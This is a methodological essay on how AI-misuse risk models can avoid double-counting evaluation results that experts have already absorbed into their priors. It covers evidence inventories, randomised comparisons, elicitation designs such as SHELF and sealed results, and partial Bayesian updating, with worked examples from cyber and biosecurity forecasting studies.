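The easiest check is a dated list of evidence for each expert. The modeller lists every result he plans to use in the update, and each expert says whether and when she saw it and whether she helped produce it. Jackson and colleagues name benchmarks, red-team exercises (simulated attacks that test a system) and incidents as evidence for updating a risk model, so the list should cover all of these. If a result came out after the elicitation, the modeller can usually rule out overlap from the dates alone, unless an expert had early access.

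In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US drug regulator, the FDA, asks companies to describe each outside source that informed a prior, and each source they excluded and why. The main concern is that a company might pick only favourable studies, but a reviewer could also use the list to check for overlap with the data used to update the prior.

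An expert's sources are harder to list than a company's because she may have forgotten an evaluation, or heard its result from a colleague without knowing where it came from. Asking her about specific results is therefore more useful than asking what she has read lately. The modeller should ask after she has given her estimate, so that the question doesn't remind her of the evaluation beforehand.

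The dates may be easier to check for an automated system such as Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY. A reviewer could compare the date of each component prior with the date of the first interaction in the log.

An inventory can show that an expert had seen a result, but not how much it affected her prior. It is most useful for ruling out double counting. If an expert had seen neither the evaluation nor anything derived from it, w is zero and the analyst can safely update her prior.

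### Searching the written reasons

Many elicitations also ask experts to explain their estimates, so a reviewer can search the explanations for mentions of the evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, summarizes its experts' discussion. The experts compared particular BountyBench tasks with real break-ins when they discussed breaking into a network. When they discussed moving around inside one, they noted that the harder Cybench tasks would probably take a person hours.

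The experts discussed benchmarks because the questions were about benchmarks, so a search for "Cybench" would match nearly every expert. The reviewer needs to search for results, such as a score, a named AI system's performance or a known incident. The reviewer also needs each expert's own reasons from before the discussion, because a group summary doesn't show who raised which fact.

If an expert writes that AI systems "keep failing at this step", the evaluation has probably influenced her. If she writes nothing of the kind, it may have influenced her anyway. Fischhoff's students couldn't remove the effect of an outcome when he asked them to, so it would be optimistic to expect experts to report that effect reliably. (Language models used as experts need other checks, such as tests of whether they have memorised a benchmark.)

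### Is the prior more precise than its other sources allow?

An expert who has absorbed an extra result should be more certain than her other sources justify. Suppose the researcher says that, apart from the evaluation, she relied only on a few cases from her own work. The analyst judges these cases to be worth about five attempts, but her Beta(1, 14) prior has an effective sample size of fifteen. The ten unexplained attempts match the size of the evaluation, which suggests a w of about 1. If she had stated Beta(1, 9), five attempts would have been unexplained, suggesting a w of about 0.5.

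How much the researcher seems to have learned depends on how the analyst measures effective sample size. If the analyst calculates the measure that Neuenschwander and colleagues propose directly on the chance of success, every Beta(1, b) prior with b above 1 has an effective sample size of 1, so the researcher would seem to have learned nothing between Beta(1, 4) and Beta(1, 14). On the log-odds scale, the same measure gives these two priors the expected effective sample sizes of 5 and 15.

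Overconfidence is a more serious problem. In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) treat an expert as a measuring instrument that may be biased and whose stated accuracy may be wrong. They used an earlier study in which six fisheries experts judged how depleted various fish stocks were. Some of the stocks were simulated, and the true answers were known. The experts tended to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, and the more experienced experts judged their own uncertainty better.

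A risk modeller could likewise ask the researcher some questions with known answers before reading much into her effective sample size. If her distributions are usually three times as informative as they should be, her fifteen attempts should count as only five, and the evidence of overlap disappears. There is some reason to worry about this in AI risk modelling. For each of its nine experts, SaferAI's team measured the correlation between the width of the expert's intervals and how far the expert was from the group's average. Someone who allows for disagreement might be expected to give wider intervals when further from the average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts may have set the width of their intervals much less carefully than others.

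A low effective sample size doesn't rule out overlap either. The prior fitted to the pipe-break experts' answers was equivalent to far fewer reactor-years of data than were in the record they knew.

### Comparing experts who have and haven't seen the evidence

If the inventory shows that some experts had read the evaluation and others hadn't, the analyst can compare the two groups' answers, but should use the estimates they gave before any discussion. Murray and colleagues have experts answer alone first, so their method produces these estimates, although it aggregates only the revised ones.

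People who read AI evaluations differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups' estimates can mislead. Suppose the readers had started at 30%, with a prior worth five attempts, and correctly lowered their estimate to 10% after the ten failures. If the non-readers had been at 10% all along, the two groups would now agree, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the evaluation had no effect.

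The modeller can use random assignment to test for double counting. The modeller finds experts who haven't seen the evaluation, gives them all the same background material, and also gives the evaluation to a randomly chosen half. Each expert then answers alone. Afterwards, the other half can have the evaluation too, so everyone has it for the group discussion.

On average, the two halves should have started from the same place, so the gap between them measures the evaluation's influence. Let $m_0$ be the mean estimate without the evaluation, $m_1$ the mean with it, f the success rate in the evaluation, n its number of attempts, and N the effective sample size of the priors given without it. For a chance of success,

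$$w \;=\; \frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_1-f}.$$

Comparing the priors of experts who knew the evaluation's results with the priors of those who didn't gives an estimate of w, the share of the evaluation's evidence that the first group had already counted. In the running example, the prior without the evaluation has the weight of 5 observations (N = 5), and the evaluation adds 10 observations (n = 10) with an observed rate of zero (f = 0). Suppose the experts who didn't know the results give an average estimate of 20%. If those who knew them average 10%, w is 0.5, and if they average 6.7%, w is 1. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst estimates w by dividing the difference between the two groups' average log-odds by the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood ratio.

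The half who didn't see the evaluation also supplied baseline priors, which the analyst can simply update. The estimate of w is more useful for older evidence that the whole panel already knew. It may not transfer perfectly, because someone who read the results that morning could react differently from someone who read them a year earlier.

#### Small panels and famous results

Suppose a modeller splits a panel of nine, the size of SaferAI's, into groups of four and five, and the experts' best guesses have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. If a typical answer is 20%, about two thirds of the guesses would fall between 8% and 40%. Fully absorbing the ten failures would shift the average by about 1.25 in log-odds, but the 95% margin of error on the gap between groups would be about 1.3, so the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish full overlap from none. To have an 80% chance of telling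 a w of 1 from a w of 0.5, the modeller would need about 80 experts in each group.

A small panel can do better if the modeller randomises by question as well as by person. The ransomware model had ten parameters, so nine experts could supply 90 answers, and each expert could receive the evidence for a random half of the parameters. If the answers were independent, this would be like having 45 experts in each group. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one benchmark is often relevant to several parameters, and an expert who reads about it for one question will remember it for the next.

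The experiment can also mislead when experts have already read the evaluation. If all of them have, both halves will give about 6.7% and the gap will be zero, just as if nobody had reacted to it. If only half of the comparison group has read it, that group will average about 13%, and the formula (with N still at 5) will give a w of 0.5 when the true value is 1. The modeller therefore needs the inventory to interpret the experiment.

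Experts will probably often know benchmark results before they give their priors. SaferAI chose benchmarks that were, among other things, "community validated and credible", which is sensible but favours benchmarks that experts already follow. A randomised comparison works best with unpublished results.

### Why agreement with the data proves little

Statisticians have many ways to compare a prior with data. Researchers have used one of them, the data agreement criterion, on experts' priors. Bousquet introduced it in 2008, and *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) extended it to several experts at once.

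The criterion uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much information is lost when one distribution stands in for another. It is zero if the two are identical. The analyst starts with a very vague benchmark prior, $\pi^J$, and updates it on the data to get $\pi^J(\cdot \mid y)$, which represents what the data say almost on their own. The score for expert d, whose prior is $\pi_d$, is

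$$\text{DAC}_d \;=\; \frac{KL\big[\pi^J(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,\pi_d\big]}{KL\big[\pi^J(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,\pi^J\big]}.$$

A score above 1 means the expert's prior fits the data worse than the vague benchmark, which counts as disagreement. In one example, the data give a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expert's prior has mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the benchmark has variance 900. The divergence from the data is 0.125 for the expert's prior and 2.902 for the benchmark, so the score is 0.125 / 2.902 = 0.043.

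Veen's team tried this on four directors of a large financial institution, who forecast average turnover per professional for the first quarter of 2016. Their scores were 0.56, 1.12, 2.26 and 0.07. The cut-off was sensitive to the choice of benchmark. With a much wider one, even the director who scored 2.26 would have counted as agreeing with the data, though the ranking stayed the same. The team also compared the directors using Bayes factors. A coding error distorted these, but according to Veen and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), the main conclusions hold.

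Veen and colleagues conclude that decision-makers would be wise to consult the director who scored 0.07. That is reasonable for a forecast. But if the directors had answered after the quarter's figures had circulated in the office, this director might have earned the same score just by having read them.

The running example has the same ambiguity. With a uniform benchmark, the researcher's original Beta(1, 4) scores 0.25 against the ten failures. After she reads about them, her Beta(1, 14) scores 0.02, which makes her look like a much better expert. An analyst who chose experts by this score would favour those whose priors he should be most reluctant to update. However, someone who had never seen the evaluation but understood the attack well enough to state Beta(1, 14) would also score 0.02.

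Lek and Van De Schoot (2019), in *How the Choice of Distance Measure Influences the Detection of Prior-Data Conflict*, examine whether the criterion and an alternative give different results with other measures of distance. That matters for finding conflicts, but no such measure can distinguish between these two experts, because their distributions are identical.

#### Tests that look for conflict

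Most software looks for the opposite problem, data that are surprising under the prior. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes a recent package for clinical trials that reports several such diagnostics. It summarises the prior by a mean $\mu_\pi$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the data by an estimate $\mu_\ell$ and standard error $\sigma_\ell$, and then calculates

$$z \;=\; \frac{\mu_\ell-\mu_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_\ell^2}}.$$

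A large z in either direction gives a small p-value and a warning. The package also reports measures of overlap and divergence, but Penn points out that they all depend on the same distance between prior and data, so they are not independent evidence.

In one of Penn's examples, the prior for a response rate has a mean of 0.35 and 18 of 40 patients respond. The p-value is 0.43 and the package reports no conflict. If the expert had already taken full account of those 40 patients' results in the prior, the p-value would rise to about 0.73. The result would look even more reassuring, and the analyst would then count the patients twice.

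Double counting can also hide a real conflict between the prior and the data. Suppose the researcher starts at Beta(1, 4) and the AI system then succeeds in eight of the ten attempts. Under that prior, the chance of eight or more successes is only 1.5%, which should make an analyst ask whether the researcher had misunderstood the attack or the evaluation was too easy. If the researcher reads the result first and moves to Beta(9, 6), that chance becomes 23%, and the analyst no longer sees the conflict.

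A posterior predictive check compares data with the predictions of a model already fitted to those data. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) explains that such checks are conservative mainly because they use the data twice. An analyst who checks an expert's prior against evidence the expert has already read is unknowingly running much the same kind of check.

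Double counting is easier to detect with many parameters. A well-calibrated expert who hasn't seen the data will miss by about as much as her stated uncertainty implies, however skilled she is, so z should be beyond 1 in either direction about 32% of the time. If she had fully absorbed evidence twice as informative as her baseline, z would be beyond 1 only about 2.5% of the time. With separate evidence on 20 parameters, the analyst would expect about six such misses in the first case and probably none or one in the second. Overconfidence would add misses and could hide the overlap, while intervals that are too wide would make a panel that hadn't seen the data look as if it had.

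### An audit of one parameter

A reviewer can combine these checks without running a new study. In an invented example, a modeller is estimating the chance that attackers using a certain AI system gain administrator rights once they are inside a network. He asked six experts in March, and the median expert gave Beta(3, 27), with a mean of 10%. He now wants to update this prior on an evaluation in which the system succeeded once in 20 attempts, which would give Beta(4, 46), with a mean of 8%.

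| Reviewer's question | Finding | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Could the experts have seen the evaluation? | The developer published it in January | Overlap is possible |
| Which of them had? | Five of the six, including one who helped run it | Overlap is likely |
| Do their reasons use the result? | Three write that the system rarely gains these rights in tests | w is probably above zero |
| Do other sources explain the prior's precision? | The prior is worth 30 attempts and the other sources about 10 | w is about 1, unless the experts are overconfident |
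| Did the unexposed expert answer differently? | Alone, she said 20%, while the others averaged 10% | w is about 1, but this rests on one person |
| Would overlap change the result? | The chance that the parameter exceeds 15% is 5% if w is 0, and 17% if w is 1 | The question is worth settling |

None of these findings would be convincing alone, since the experts could be overconfident and the sixth could just be more pessimistic than her colleagues. But all of the findings suggest double counting, and the planned update improves the estimate only if w is below about one half. The reviewer should ask the modeller for evidence that w is that low. Until the modeller has some, the median expert's 10% is the better estimate.

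## How can an elicitation keep prior knowledge apart from data?

The reviewer in that audit had to rely on indirect signs because nobody had recorded what the six experts thought before the developer published its evaluation in January. A modeller who plans ahead can avoid this by choosing from seven designs, most of which can be combined.

### Recording priors before the results exist

The modeller defines the parameter and the data he expects, asks each expert for a distribution, and stores the dated answers where nobody can change them. When the results arrive, he uses them to update the stored priors. Because the results didn't exist when the experts answered, w is zero.

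*Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes how investigators did this for MYPAN, the trial mentioned earlier of two drugs for a blood-vessel disease that affects about one child in a million. A conventional trial would have needed 513 patients on each drug and well over 30 years to recruit them, but the investigators expected to find only 40 patients in all.

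Fifteen specialists from across Europe and Turkey met for two days with four statisticians. Each expert answered a questionnaire alone, saw the answers plotted as a curve, and could change them until the curve matched their beliefs. The group then worked towards a shared prior and waited overnight before agreeing on it. The statisticians also showed how hypothetical trial results would change the prior, so the experts could see what their answers implied without learning anything about the drugs. When the experts saw how many patients' data their opinion about the difference between the drugs was equivalent to, they expressed less certainty. Their revised opinion was still equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug, about twice as many as the trial would have.

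The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt have urged researchers to collect forecasts of their results in a similar way. Active Site, a nonprofit, collected such forecasts for a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

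Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 27% with language models and 12% without. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 16% and 8%. Virologists were furthest away, at 40% and 30%. Hong and colleagues note that this fits evidence from DellaVigna and Vivalt that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects.

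Suppose a modeller had given the median forecast of 27% the weight of 20 participants. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded in the trial, and updating the forecast on that result gives 9.7%. If he had asked for a prior after the trial, a well-informed expert might have already taken the result into account and told him 9.7%. Updating on the trial again would have lowered the estimate to 7.7%.

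The main drawback is the wait for results, and the design fails if someone learns them early. An elicitation date before publication doesn't rule this out, because an expert who helps run an evaluation can know the outcome weeks earlier. But people can still make unbiased decisions after data collection ends if they haven't seen the data. Hong's team, for example, lowered the standard for success at one task after the trial ended, but before the investigators and analysts knew which participants had used language models.

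Recording doctors' priors before a trial also lets investigators judge whether its early results would convince those doctors to change their practice, according to an argument cited in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*. A risk modeller could make the same judgement about a regulator who began as a sceptic.

### Agreeing on a cut-off and an evidence file

Some evidence already exists for most AI risk parameters. The modeller can choose a cut-off date, collect the relevant evidence up to that date in a file, have every expert read it, and update only on data produced later. The nuclear analysts reconstructed such a cut-off from the dates of the pipe-break elicitation, but setting one in advance is easier.

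The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, suits this design. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes its steps. After some training, the experts declare any interests, describe their expertise and name the evidence behind their judgements. SHELF includes templates for organising this evidence. Each expert then privately gives a range, a median and quartiles for the parameter. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting distributions, and the group discusses them and tries to agree on one.

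Experts may never fully agree, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all their evidence. This also helps to prevent double counting, because the modeller needs to know only what the observer has seen, not what each expert remembers. However, experts will mention facts in the discussion that aren't in the file, so someone has to write them down and add them to it.

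The modeller should ask experts to read everything in the file, but let them also use anything else they knew up to the cut-off. Restricting them to the file would require them to ignore other things they know, which people do badly. The file also ensures that old evidence isn't lost. If one expert has missed an evaluation from before the cut-off, the modeller can't add it to the group's prior later without counting it twice for colleagues who already knew about it.

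*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials, more than half of which used some version of SHELF. Organisers often send experts a dossier of evidence in advance but can't make them read it, so some organisers go through it again at the meeting. Experts can then point out studies missing from the dossier, which a risk modeller might otherwise enter later as new data.

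Some researchers worry that experts who receive a dossier will treat the elicitation as a test and try to match the evidence in the dossier. One team that Morgan and colleagues describe told its experts that it wanted their own opinions, which might differ from the evidence for many reasons. Experts who match the dossier don't cause double counting as long as the modeller updates only on later data, but they add nothing he couldn't have worked out from the dossier himself.

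The design is weakest for evidence produced near the cut-off. A developer might run an evaluation in March, mention it at a conference in April and publish it in May. The modeller should decide in writing whether the evaluation belongs to the prior or to the update, preferably before he knows the result. The file also needs maintenance. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted a system for tracking the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are.

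### Holding part of an evaluation back

Finished evaluations can still provide new data if the experts haven't seen the results. The evaluator shows them part of the results, or none, and seals the rest until they have given their priors. The modeller then updates only on the sealed part.

The MYPAN investigators had data in reserve from MYCYC, another trial that had compared the same two drugs in 132 adults and eight children with related diseases. That trial was complete but its results had not yet been published, so the investigators could treat them as new data.

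A modeller can also use sealed results to test his experts. In one established method, organisers give more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers only the organisers know. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that these questions would ideally come from experiments that report soon after the elicitation. But a modeller who weights the experts by a sealed result shouldn't also update their combined prior on it, because applying Bayes' rule to an average of the experts' distributions already shifts weight towards those who predicted the result best.

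An announced total can reveal sealed results to experts who already know the rest. Suppose the experts know that an AI system solved 5 of the first 20 tasks, and the results for the other 20 are sealed. If the developer announces that the system solved 12 of all 40, the experts can work out that it solved 7 of the sealed 20.

Even if the sealed half stays secret, it may add little new information, because any flaws in the evaluation affect both halves. If the two halves' errors have a correlation of 0.8, then by the earlier formula the sealed half adds only about 11% as much information as the experts already have from the other half. The evaluator can reduce the correlation by sealing whole types of task instead of a random selection, but the two parts may then measure different abilities.

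An evaluator shouldn't withhold alarming results from people who need to act on them, but she can usually keep them from nine experts for a week.

### Revealing the evidence in stages

Forensic scientists use sequential unmasking to deal with a similar problem. An examiner who has seen a suspect's DNA profile may read an ambiguous crime-scene sample as a match. Under sequential unmasking, an examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the conclusion before seeing the suspect's profile.

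Each expert first gives an estimate without the new evidence. The modeller then reveals one item of evidence, records the expert's new estimate, and repeats this for each remaining item.

After the experts had settled their priors, the MYPAN investigators described the design of the MYCYC trial but not its results. Each expert judged how closely the remission rates in the two trials would be related, and the group agreed on an answer. The investigators then showed the MYCYC results and updated the priors. The most likely remission rate rose from 70% to 74% on one drug and from 65% to 71% on the other.

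Seeing the results first might have led the experts to judge MYCYC more relevant if it supported their opinions. But the investigators partly lost the benefit of asking beforehand, because they invited the experts to revise their relevance judgements after seeing the results. A revision can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also let the results determine how much weight they receive. A modeller who allows revisions should keep both the original and revised judgements and report how much they differ.

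The modeller should base the formal update on the estimate the expert gave before the reveal. The later estimate shows how she responds to evidence, so the modeller can use it to estimate her w. But the procedure may lower w. Hanea and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol, in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. In several IDEA datasets, experts stayed close to their original answers unless they heard good reasons to move. An expert who reads about an evaluation at home, without first writing down an estimate, may move further.

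The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed forecasters in stages. Three months after its original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial and again estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. Revealing the trial results and the predictions separately would have separated their effects, but would have required another survey round.

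### Asking about every possible result in advance

Experts can also do the updating themselves before the data arrive. The modeller lists the possible results and asks the experts to estimate the parameter under each one. Once the actual result is known, the modeller uses the matching estimate without updating it further. SaferAI's questions about Cybench tasks work this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a large 2025 study of this kind. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers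 troubleshooting experiments.

That was one of thirteen capability scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median estimate was 1.25% for another scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted safeguards against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

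Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. A modeller who accepts the experts' answers should therefore replace 0.3% with 1.5%, but shouldn't then treat o3's score as further evidence. The two estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 5, and applying it again would raise the risk to about 7%.

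Conditional answers also allow a check for consistency. Writing E for the epidemic and C for the condition that AI passes the test in time,

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C).$$

If P(E) is 0.3% and P(E | C) is 1.5%, then P(C) can't be more than 20%. This fits the participants' belief that the result was years away. Group medians don't have to satisfy the equation, but each expert's own answers should, so an expert who gave the same two estimates and thought C was likely would have contradicted herself.

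It is less clear that the 1.5% was a good guide once o3 had passed. The question was conditional on AI reaching the threshold in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who expected this after 2030 had to imagine surprisingly fast progress, and may have assumed that AI would be better at many other things too. The laboratory trial suggests otherwise, since participants who could use o3 and other models completed the core tasks no more often than those who could not.

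The institute's later survey gives another reason for doubt. Its forecasters estimated the risk of a similar outbreak after o3's score had become public, and their median was 0.3%, not 1.5%. They may not have been the same forecasters as before, and some may not have known the score. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people don't always change their estimates as they said they would. A modeller who uses this design should ask at least some of the experts again after the condition is met.

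The design also requires many questions. SaferAI's experts had to give 50 best guesses for a single model. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, although nobody has measured how more questions affect the answers. At that rate, the 50 guesses would take two and a half days. Even then, the actual result may fall between the listed results or come from a benchmark the questions didn't cover.

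### Asking separately what the data would mean

Bayes' rule needs a prior and a likelihood, and different people can supply them. The prior can come from security specialists, who know how attackers work, and the likelihood from the evaluators, who know how hard their test is and what it leaves out. Before the results are available, the modeller can ask the evaluators how probable each outcome would be for various values of the parameter.

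For a yes-or-no question, an expert can express the strength of the evidence with two numbers, its probability if the answer is yes and its probability if the answer is no. Suppose an evaluator says that an AI system capable of a certain attack would pass her test 90% of the time, and one that isn't would pass 18% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the system being capable. When the unknown is a probability of success, the modeller can ask how many real attempts each laboratory attempt is worth. If the answer is half, ten laboratory failures count as five real ones.

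Recording this discount separately also helps show whether an expert whose estimate moved only part of the way under-reacted or deliberately gave the attempts less weight. If the evaluators have already said how much weight the attempts deserve, the person running the elicitation can apply the discount and compare the expert's answer with the result. The MYPAN experts did something similar when they judged the relevance of MYCYC before seeing its results.

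The modeller should avoid just asking an expert to predict the evaluation's result, because her answer would combine her beliefs about attackers with her beliefs about the test. If he asks about the test after the results are out, hindsight may make the results seem more predictable than they were. Even if hindsight doesn't affect the likelihood she gives, the data will be counted twice if her prior already includes them.

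### Letting the experts use everything

The remaining design does not separate the prior from the data. The modeller shows the experts all the evidence, asks what they now believe, treats the answer as a posterior and makes no update. The pipe-break experts gave their original estimates this way.

Asking experts for new estimates works well when conditions change quickly. Falconer and colleagues suggest that this may be better than updating the old estimates for a company that has changed its security system after a breach. AI systems and the defences against them change often, so many estimates of AI risk will need replacing anyway.

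The modeller depends on the experts to weigh the evidence correctly in their heads, and the experiments described earlier show that people can under-react or over-react. He also has to consult the experts again whenever something important happens. But he avoids the second update, which makes the estimate worse if w is above about one half.

The design usually fails later, when someone else mistakes an estimate that already reflects the data for a prior. For example, the outbreak estimate of 0.2% from the institute's follow-up survey already reflects the laboratory trial. Each such estimate should therefore carry a date and a list of the evidence the experts had seen.

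### Choosing a design

| Design | Data for the formal update | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors recorded before results | All the results | Waiting for them | An expert learns them early |
| Cut-off and evidence file | Anything produced after the cut-off | Compiling and maintaining the file | Important evidence falls near the cut-off |
| Held-back data | The sealed part | Keeping results secret | The sealed part leaks or adds little |
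| Staged reveal | Each item, applied to the estimate before it | Extra rounds of questions | Experts already know the next item |
| Conditional estimates | None, because the result selects an answer | Many questions | The actual result matches none of the conditions |
| Separate likelihood | Any data not already in the prior | Consulting people who know the test | The prior already includes the data |
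| Experts use everything | None | A new elicitation after each major result | Someone later takes the answer for a prior |

Recording priors in advance protects best against double counting, and it takes little extra work if the modeller was going to consult experts anyway. Conditional estimates suit benchmarks whose possible scores are easy to list. If the experts already know all the important evidence and no new data are coming, the honest choice is to let them use everything they know.

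### A schedule around a model release

Suppose a developer plans to release an AI system on 1 June, with a system card that reports 20 attempts at the attack step in the running example. The modeller could combine several of the designs:

- In early April, he fixes the cut-off and sends the experts the evidence file. He asks the evaluators what their test will be worth, and they say that each laboratory attempt counts as half a real one.
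- In mid-April, experts with no access to the evaluation answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Their combined prior is Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 20%. He records it with a date, along with the evaluators' discount.
- On 1 June, the system card reports that all 20 attempts failed. He counts them as ten failures and gets Beta(1, 14), with a mean of 6.7%.
- In mid-June, the experts read the card and give new estimates. He uses these only as a check. If they average 12%, he asks why, and may learn that the test left out a tool that real attackers would use.
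- In September, an uplift study reports that 3 of 30 people using the system completed the step.

Before adding this result, the modeller compares it with his current estimate, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. Beta(1, 14) predicts an average of two successes among 30 people and gives a 31% chance of three or more. The result is unsurprising, so the modeller adds it and gets Beta(4, 41), with a mean of 8.9%. For simplicity, this counts each participant as one real attempt. If eight people had succeeded, the model would have given only a 3% chance of eight or more, and the modeller should find out whether the model or the study was wrong before combining them.

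If the developer replaces the system in December, the modeller can put the old results in a new evidence file and, before the new system's evaluation comes out, ask the experts how much they can infer about it from those results. He shouldn't simply carry Beta(4, 41) over to the new system.

The schedule depends on the panel meeting before 1 June. If the experts can't meet until July, they will probably have read the system card, and the modeller can no longer use the 20 attempts it reports as new data. But if the evaluators had run another 20 attempts on different tasks and kept the results sealed, the modeller could still update on those.

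## What can be done when the experts already know the data?

If the panel in that schedule meets in July, its members will already have read the system card, and asking them to ignore it will probably not work. The modeller can still use both their stated priors and the evaluation they read about, as long as he allows for the overlap.

### Applying only the missing share

In the running example, the security researcher states Beta(1, 14) after reading about ten failed attempts. Her prior contains the likelihood raised to the power w, her overlap weight, so the modeller should multiply by only the remaining 1 − w:

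$$p_s(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{1-w} \;\propto\; p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^{w}\,p(y \mid \theta)^{1-w} \;=\; p_0(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta).$$

For ten failures, the result is

$$\text{Beta}\big(1,\; 14+10(1-w)\big).$$

He adds nothing if w is 1, five failures if w is 0.5 and all ten if w is 0, which gives the same posterior means as before, from 0.067 down to 0.04. If she over-reacted, 1 − w is negative and he subtracts failures.

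Sometimes he doesn't need w. If the researcher had read about only five of the ten attempts, he could add the other five in full.

Otherwise he has to estimate w, for example from an audit or a randomised comparison. If he uses w′ when the true value is w, the likelihood ends up with an exponent of 1 + w − w′ instead of 1, so the exponent is off by as much as his estimate. If he knows only that w lies between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 keeps the error to at most one half, whereas a full update or no update could be wrong by 1. But he usually knows more. If every expert has read the evaluation and cites it, w is more likely to be near 1 than near 0, and he should update little or not at all.

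When w is unknown, the modeller should report the range of answers, because a single number would hide most of the uncertainty. Here the spread in the mean may not matter much, but the chance that attackers succeed more than 20% of the time could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%. For the earlier yes-or-no question, the range is 36% to 74%.

The modeller can also ask how large w would have to be to change a decision. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check for clinical trials. Given a statistically significant result, the analyst calculates how sceptical someone would have had to be beforehand to remain unconvinced by it. Readers can then judge whether that much scepticism is reasonable.

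Suppose a regulator will accept the AI system only if there is less than a 5% chance that attackers succeed more than 15% of the time. That chance is about 10% if w is 1 and 2% if w is 0, and it reaches 5% when w is about 0.56, so the regulator can accept the system only if the experts had absorbed less than about 56% of the evaluation. Whether w is below 0.56 is easier to argue about than its exact value, and in this case I expect most reviewers to say it is not.

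In a risk model with several steps, the same experts probably absorbed the evaluations of different steps to a similar degree. The modeller therefore shouldn't let w vary independently from step to step, because the errors would then seem to cancel. He can instead draw one value of w for each simulation run and use it at every step. For the five-step attack described earlier, the overall estimate then varies by a factor of about 13.

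### Dividing the evidence back out

A modeller may want the baseline prior, perhaps to show how much of an estimate comes from opinion or to replace faulty evidence. He can get it by dividing the stated prior by the likelihood. If the researcher fully absorbed the ten failures, this takes her prior from Beta(1, 14) back to Beta(1, 4). If the laboratory later announces that four of the attempts used a broken tool, the modeller can put back only the six valid ones, which gives Beta(1, 10), with a mean of 0.091. But if the data are sound and w is 1, there is no point in dividing them out and multiplying them back in, because this returns the stated prior.

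Held and colleagues trace this kind of calculation to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extra-sensory perception in 1950. Someone guesses a series of random digits, and each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of extra-sensory perception by ten. A person who would start to believe in it only after 20 correct guesses in a row must have begun with odds of about 1 in 10^20. Good called this the device of imaginary results. A modeller could similarly ask an expert how many successes in a row would once have convinced her that attackers usually complete a step. She might find this easier than naming a probability, but she would still have to set aside what she has since read.

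Division works well when the analyst knows exactly what went into an estimate. In Held's main example, the pooled estimate from seven trials is that corticosteroids multiply the odds of death for hospitalised COVID-19 patients by 0.66. The RECOVERY trial contributes the most to this estimate. On the log-odds scale, the pooled estimate is −0.42 with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 83.8. Subtracting RECOVERY's contribution leaves an estimate of −0.26 with a precision of 36.1, which means multiplying the odds by about 0.77. The analysts could then compare RECOVERY with a prior that excluded it, and they found little conflict.

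Experts have no such record in their minds, and the division fails if w is too large for the stated prior. If the researcher had stated Beta(1, 8), dividing out all ten failures would give Beta(1, −2), which is not a probability distribution, so her w must be below 0.8. For normal distributions, Held and colleagues point out that the final estimate must be more precise than the data alone.

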